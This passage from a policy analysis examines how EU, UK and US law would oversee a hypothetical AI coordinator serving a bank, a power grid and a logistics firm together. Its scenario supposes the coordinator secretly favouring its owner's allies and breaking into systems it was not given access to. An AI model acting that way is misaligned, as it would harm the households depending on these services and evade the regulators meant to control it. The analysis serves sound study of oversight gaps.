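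A coordinator on the market by December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a vendor that sells one unit in November 2027 can sell the same model to fifty more grid operators in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private grid operator could keep using an unchanged system indefinitely. AI companies rarely leave a product unchanged for long, so most exemptions will probably end with an update, although vendors will have a good reason to call each update minor.

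The Act also requires banks to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use AI to score borrowers. It exempts critical infrastructure from this assessment, so this rule would not require the grid operator to consider how its program might treat a newspaper during a shortage.

National market surveillance authorities can order a vendor to correct a high-risk system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If the vendor also developed the general-purpose model the system runs on, supervision normally moves to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects such a vendor of a breach can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait four months for an answer.

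The AI Office's exclusive role under the Omnibus does not cover critical infrastructure. A vendor that built its own model could answer to a national authority for its grid program's power cuts and to the AI Office for its loan program's scores, while the bank using those scores answered to its financial supervisor. The amended article does not specify which authority is in charge when the two programs are one system.

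### DORA and NIS2

EU banks must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. Before a bank hands an important function to a technology supplier, it must consider whether it could replace that supplier and must plan how to end the arrangement.

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical. They consider how badly its failure would damage financial services, which institutions rely on it, and how easily those institutions could replace it. They have designated 19 suppliers so far, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. Because these criteria concern financial services, a vendor that served many power grids but only one bank would almost certainly not qualify.

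One of the three authorities leads oversight of each designated supplier. It can inspect the supplier and recommend changes. The supplier may decline a recommendation if it explains why, but it faces daily penalties for withholding information. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their contracts with the supplier.

The grid operator comes under NIS2, the EU's second directive on network and information security. Member states had to apply it from 18 October 2024, although many were late. The directive requires companies in listed sectors to manage cyber risks, including those from their suppliers, and to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. The authorities can give the most important companies binding instructions. The directive covers only part of the logistics sector, including couriers, ports and shipping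 companies of sufficient size, but generally not ordinary road hauliers.

DORA and NIS2 are meant to keep services running and protect them from attackers, so they deal mainly with single points of failure. An AI coordinator that never broke down but secretly favoured its owner's friends would probably meet most of their requirements.

### Critical third parties in Britain

Britain has no general AI law, but since July 2026 its financial regulators have directly overseen some technology suppliers. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but bind only designated suppliers, as National Law Review explains. There were no designated suppliers for the first year and a half.

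The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists them as the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle's British company. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury named five more on 17 November: the BlackRock company behind Aladdin, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

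Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise them jointly. The regulators can give a supplier directions and, if it breaks the rules, stop it from serving financial firms.

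UK financial regulators can oversee only the systemic services that a supplier provides to the financial sector, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). If the Treasury designated the vendor of the coordinating AI, the Bank of England could examine how it holds back payments but not how it selects which homes lose power.

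Regulators outside finance have no guaranteed part in the decision to designate a supplier. The Treasury must consult the financial regulators, the supplier and anyone else it considers appropriate, which may include other departments or regulators (HM Treasury, 2024). The energy regulator, Ofgem, might therefore be able to warn that the same supplier also runs the grid's power cuts, but only if the Treasury chose to consult it.

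None of the nine designated companies is primarily an AI developer. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

Outside finance, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require large electricity and transport operators to manage risks to their computer systems. Ofgem and the energy department enforce the regulations for electricity. They mainly cover operators, though a bill the government introduced in November 2025 proposed letting regulators designate critical suppliers as well.

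### American guidance and the White House accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and its main federal guidance on AI in infrastructure is voluntary. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a framework of recommended responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. It covers 16 critical sectors and three kinds of danger: attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and flaws in the design or installation of AI.

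President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework in January 2025. The revocation didn't remove any legal duties, because the framework had never created any. In spring 2026, HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, an opinion piece by the former CIA official Jennifer Ewbank, still treated the framework as something to build on. It seems to survive as advice, though it is unclear how far the department still supports it.

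Ewbank also describes guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as valves and circuit breakers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published it in December 2025 with partners from six allied countries. The guidance would clearly cover the coordinator when it disconnected a district. It advises operators to keep people involved and to plan for the AI's failure, but it is also voluntary, so CISA could not use it to order a shutdown.

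The most recent federal initiative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

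The coordinator's vendor would have made promises under the accord only if it was one of the six signatories. If it built the coordinator on a signatory's model, the accord would cover the developer's controls on the model but not the grid operator's decision to rely on it. The signatories also promised to stop their models from gaining unintended access to technical systems. That could help if the coordinator broke into a system, but the bank, the grid operator and the logistics firm would have given it access intentionally.

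Most of the binding American rules are older, each written for a single sector. Grid operators must follow NERC's FERC-approved reliability standards, one of which covers risks from suppliers. Under a 1962 act, federal bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks. Rules for freight depend on the type of transport, and no single authority supervises the software that logistics firms use. States can add their own requirements. A 2025 Montana law requires companies that use AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy.

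### Does anyone have to assess the whole system?

The coordinator would have at least one possible supervisor for most of its uses, but rarely the same one twice.

| Customer | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Financial supervisors; AI Office for some vendors | Bank of England and the two other financial regulators, if the Treasury designates the vendor | Federal bank regulators |
| Grid operator | National AI and cybersecurity authorities | Ofgem and the energy department | FERC and NERC |
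| Logistics firm | Cybersecurity authorities, if the firm is in a listed category | Transport authorities, for large ports, railways and airports | Depends on the type of transport |

These supervisors could all do their jobs well and still miss the combined effect. Suppose each would intervene only if a vendor served at least 20 per cent of households in its sector, and the coordinator served 15 per cent in each of the three sectors. None would intervene, even though up to 15 per cent of households could lose electricity, payments and deliveries at the same time.

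The EU comes closest to requiring someone to look across sectors. Its 2022 directive on critical entities required member states to assess the risks to essential services by 17 January 2026, including those that arise because sectors depend on one another. But the assessment concerns disruption, and the directive defines an "incident" as an event that disrupts, or could significantly disrupt, an essential service (European Union, 2022). The assessment might never cover an AI coordinator that worked smoothly and cut off a few chosen customers.

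NIS2 allows, but does not require, national authorities, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency to jointly examine the supply chain of a critical technology. They could consider how many essential companies rely on the technology and whether alternatives exist, which is much of what a check on the coordinator would need.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict or recall such a model. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that lists four risks they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The list doesn't include one company's influence over several infrastructure sectors, though a developer could add it.

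One article of the AI Act might give national authorities something like a veto. If an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, it must demand measures against that system. An authority could argue that a coordinator with too much reach endangers the public interest, but this argument is untested. It would also work only for high-risk uses, which don't include the deliveries and the held-back payments. The authority would have to notice the problem itself, though it has no duty to look for it.

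Britain's Treasury considers only the financial system when it designates a supplier. In the United States, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force will consult infrastructure providers and AI companies and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by early February 2027. This remit to coordinate and report is much weaker than a power to block a vendor.

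Two American proposals suggest that no US body yet oversees AI across all critical sectors. After a 2024 workshop, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the sectors consider setting up a central analysis centre to examine AI safety and security across all of them. Ewbank wants the agencies responsible for each sector to receive explicit authority to assess AI agents, though this would still leave the assessments divided by sector.

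Existing law seems to cover only part of the risk from an AI system that coordinates finance, energy and supply chains. Authorities can already stop parts of such a system, and EU member states must study how their sectors depend on each other. But none of these laws requires an authority to add up one vendor's influence over a bank, a grid operator and a logistics firm, or gives it a clear power to refuse the combination as too concentrated. Some EU countries may have national laws that go further.

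### Mergers and emergencies

Merger control fills little of this gap, because the vendor can reach all three sectors by signing contracts, without buying any company. EU merger law applies when one company gains control of another. The Commission accepts that, in exceptional cases, a very important long-term supply contract can contribute to control if the companies also have structural links. A vendor that supplied the grid operator and bought a large stake in it might therefore need approval. But the Commission would then assess whether the deal harmed competition, and a bank, a grid operator and a logistics firm hardly compete with each other.

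Foreign investment screening is more relevant because it concerns security. The European Union refers to access to critical infrastructure and "the weaponisation of economic dependencies" in the recitals to its 2026 screening regulation. But screening requires an investment, usually by a foreigner, so a domestic vendor could sign up every grid operator in the country as a customer without triggering it.

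In June 2024 the US Commerce Department used a broader power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its security software to American customers in any sector. That power covers only technology linked to foreign adversaries, so Commerce could not use it against a purely American vendor just because it had become too important.

Emergency law can cover all three sectors at once. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations to protect or restore supplies of money, food, energy and fuel, as well as transport. They could probably order the bank, the grid operator and the logistics firm, all on the same day, to stop using the AI coordinator. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and within a week if Parliament doesn't approve them. The government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

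Ministers could act only if an emergency was happening or imminent. An order to stop using the coordinator would help only if all three companies had a working fallback. The Act would probably also let ministers order all three to follow the coordinator's instructions.
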